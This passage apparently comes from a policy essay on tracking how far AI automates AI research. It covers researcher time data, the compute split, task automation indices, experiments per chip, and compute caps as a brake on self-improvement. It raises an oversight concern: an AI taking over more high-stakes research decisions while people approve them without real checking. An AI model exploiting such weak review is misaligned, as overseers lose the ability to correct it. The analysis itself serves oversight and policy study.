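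| Share of research spending that goes to capital | AI replacing paid staff | Can also rise because chips become more expensive |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Growing trust in AI's research judgement | A person may approve AI's choices without really checking them |
| Task-by-task automation | Which parts of the job people still do | Misses new tasks, and a small task can delay everything |
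| Experiments per unit of compute | Better design, coding and monitoring of experiments | Rises if the experiments just get smaller |
| Pace of capability gains | Acceleration from any cause | Comes late and doesn't identify the cause |

Data on how researchers spend their time is probably the most underrated of these indicators, because it would help locate the bottleneck. Kwa's models fit the increase in Anthropic's code whether researchers now spend much less of their time on code than before or much more. A company could find out which is true by recording its researchers' time for a few weeks. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups develop time-tracking software for this.

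How a company divides its compute has a similar use. If it keeps moving chips from running AI agents to running experiments, its managers evidently think more labour is now worth less than more tests. Chan and colleagues consider the split one of the easier figures for companies to track, and a promising one for governments to collect confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Outsiders can make rough estimates from public sources, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

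Some of Chan and colleagues' measures concern oversight and would matter even if progress didn't speed up. They think it should cause serious concern if a company starts to use AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while people keep finding more defects in AI's research output, and a coding score wouldn't show either change.

Measuring automation task by task covers more of a researcher's job than measuring coding alone. A list like Epoch's shows which parts of the job a rising benchmark score is relevant to, and Anthropic has already used Epoch's scale for its automation index. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of that index by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of the year. But the list describes how people do research. Epoch points out that AI systems may never need to do some of the tasks, such as writing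 a memo that summarises their findings, and that they could make progress by routes that don't resemble human research. An index of human tasks could then stay at 80% even though the remaining 20% were no longer needed. The index could also overstate progress if the last few tasks hold up all the others.

Experiments per unit of compute would be the most direct test of whether AI is easing the compute limit. Unlike OpenAI's count of experiments per person, it wouldn't rise just because the company had bought more chips. But a team that used to run 100 experiments on 1,000 chips might switch to running 400 experiments a quarter of the size. It would then run four times as many experiments per chip, but would learn less if the smaller results didn't hold at large scale.

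A better version would keep the goal constant. A company could hold a few research problems in reserve, give the same ones to its newest AI every six months, and record how much chip time it needs to reach a set result. TasteVal does this with small tasks. An internal version could use experiments large enough to matter, though it would use chips that researchers want for other work.

People ultimately care about the pace of capability gains, and tracking it would have revealed Anthropic's acceleration whatever the cause. But this measure is slow to show a change. Even if the pace doubled, the extra progress could take more than five months to exceed the uncertainty about a single model's score. The most useful scores also come from models that the public can't see.

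Together, these measures can separate the two kinds of error. If AI's share of the code rises while experiments per chip and capability gains stay on trend, the coding alarm is false, at least until more chips arrive. If coding scores stay flat but each chip produces more useful results and AI makes more of the important decisions, there is reason to worry before the capability index shows faster progress. For now, the companies hold almost all the data needed to check this, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for it.

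### If compute is the limit

A government could try to slow AI self-improvement by restricting experiment compute, but this would work less well if labour can easily replace compute. If AI makes researchers productive enough, a company could lose many of its chips and still do research as fast as before. The table uses Greenblatt's weights to show how much researcher uplift would cancel out a given cut in experiment compute.

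| Elasticity between labour and compute | Uplift that cancels a 50% cut | Uplift that cancels a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 1.8× | 6.6× |
| 0.5 | 5.5× | Impossible |
| Near 0 (Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | Impossible | Impossible |

If Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right, AI may already have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to offset losing 90% of their experiment compute, and a cap on that compute would achieve little. If compute is a hard limit, the same cap would hold research back no matter how good the AI became. Rules on experiment compute would therefore work best if compute is a hard limit, which is also when coding automation is the least reliable warning sign of self-improvement.

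Such a rule would differ from most existing ones, which are based on the training of individual models. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024, so a company could stay within a limit on those runs and still greatly expand its experiments.

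Regulators would have trouble deciding what counts as an experiment. The same chips can test a new algorithm and later answer customers' questions, and an AI agent that writes research code uses compute without training anything. A cap on all internal compute would avoid some of this difficulty, but it would also restrict safety research, which needs experiments too. Exempting safety research would give companies a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

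Small experiments would be the hardest to control. Researchers could have developed about half of the techniques that Barnett studied using experiments on eight H100 chips, and no practical cap on a frontier company's compute would go that low. A cap would push researchers towards such small experiments, where coding speed matters most. It would also make an AI that could predict large-scale results from small tests more useful, so the regulator would need to watch for improvement in that skill, which coding benchmarks don't measure.
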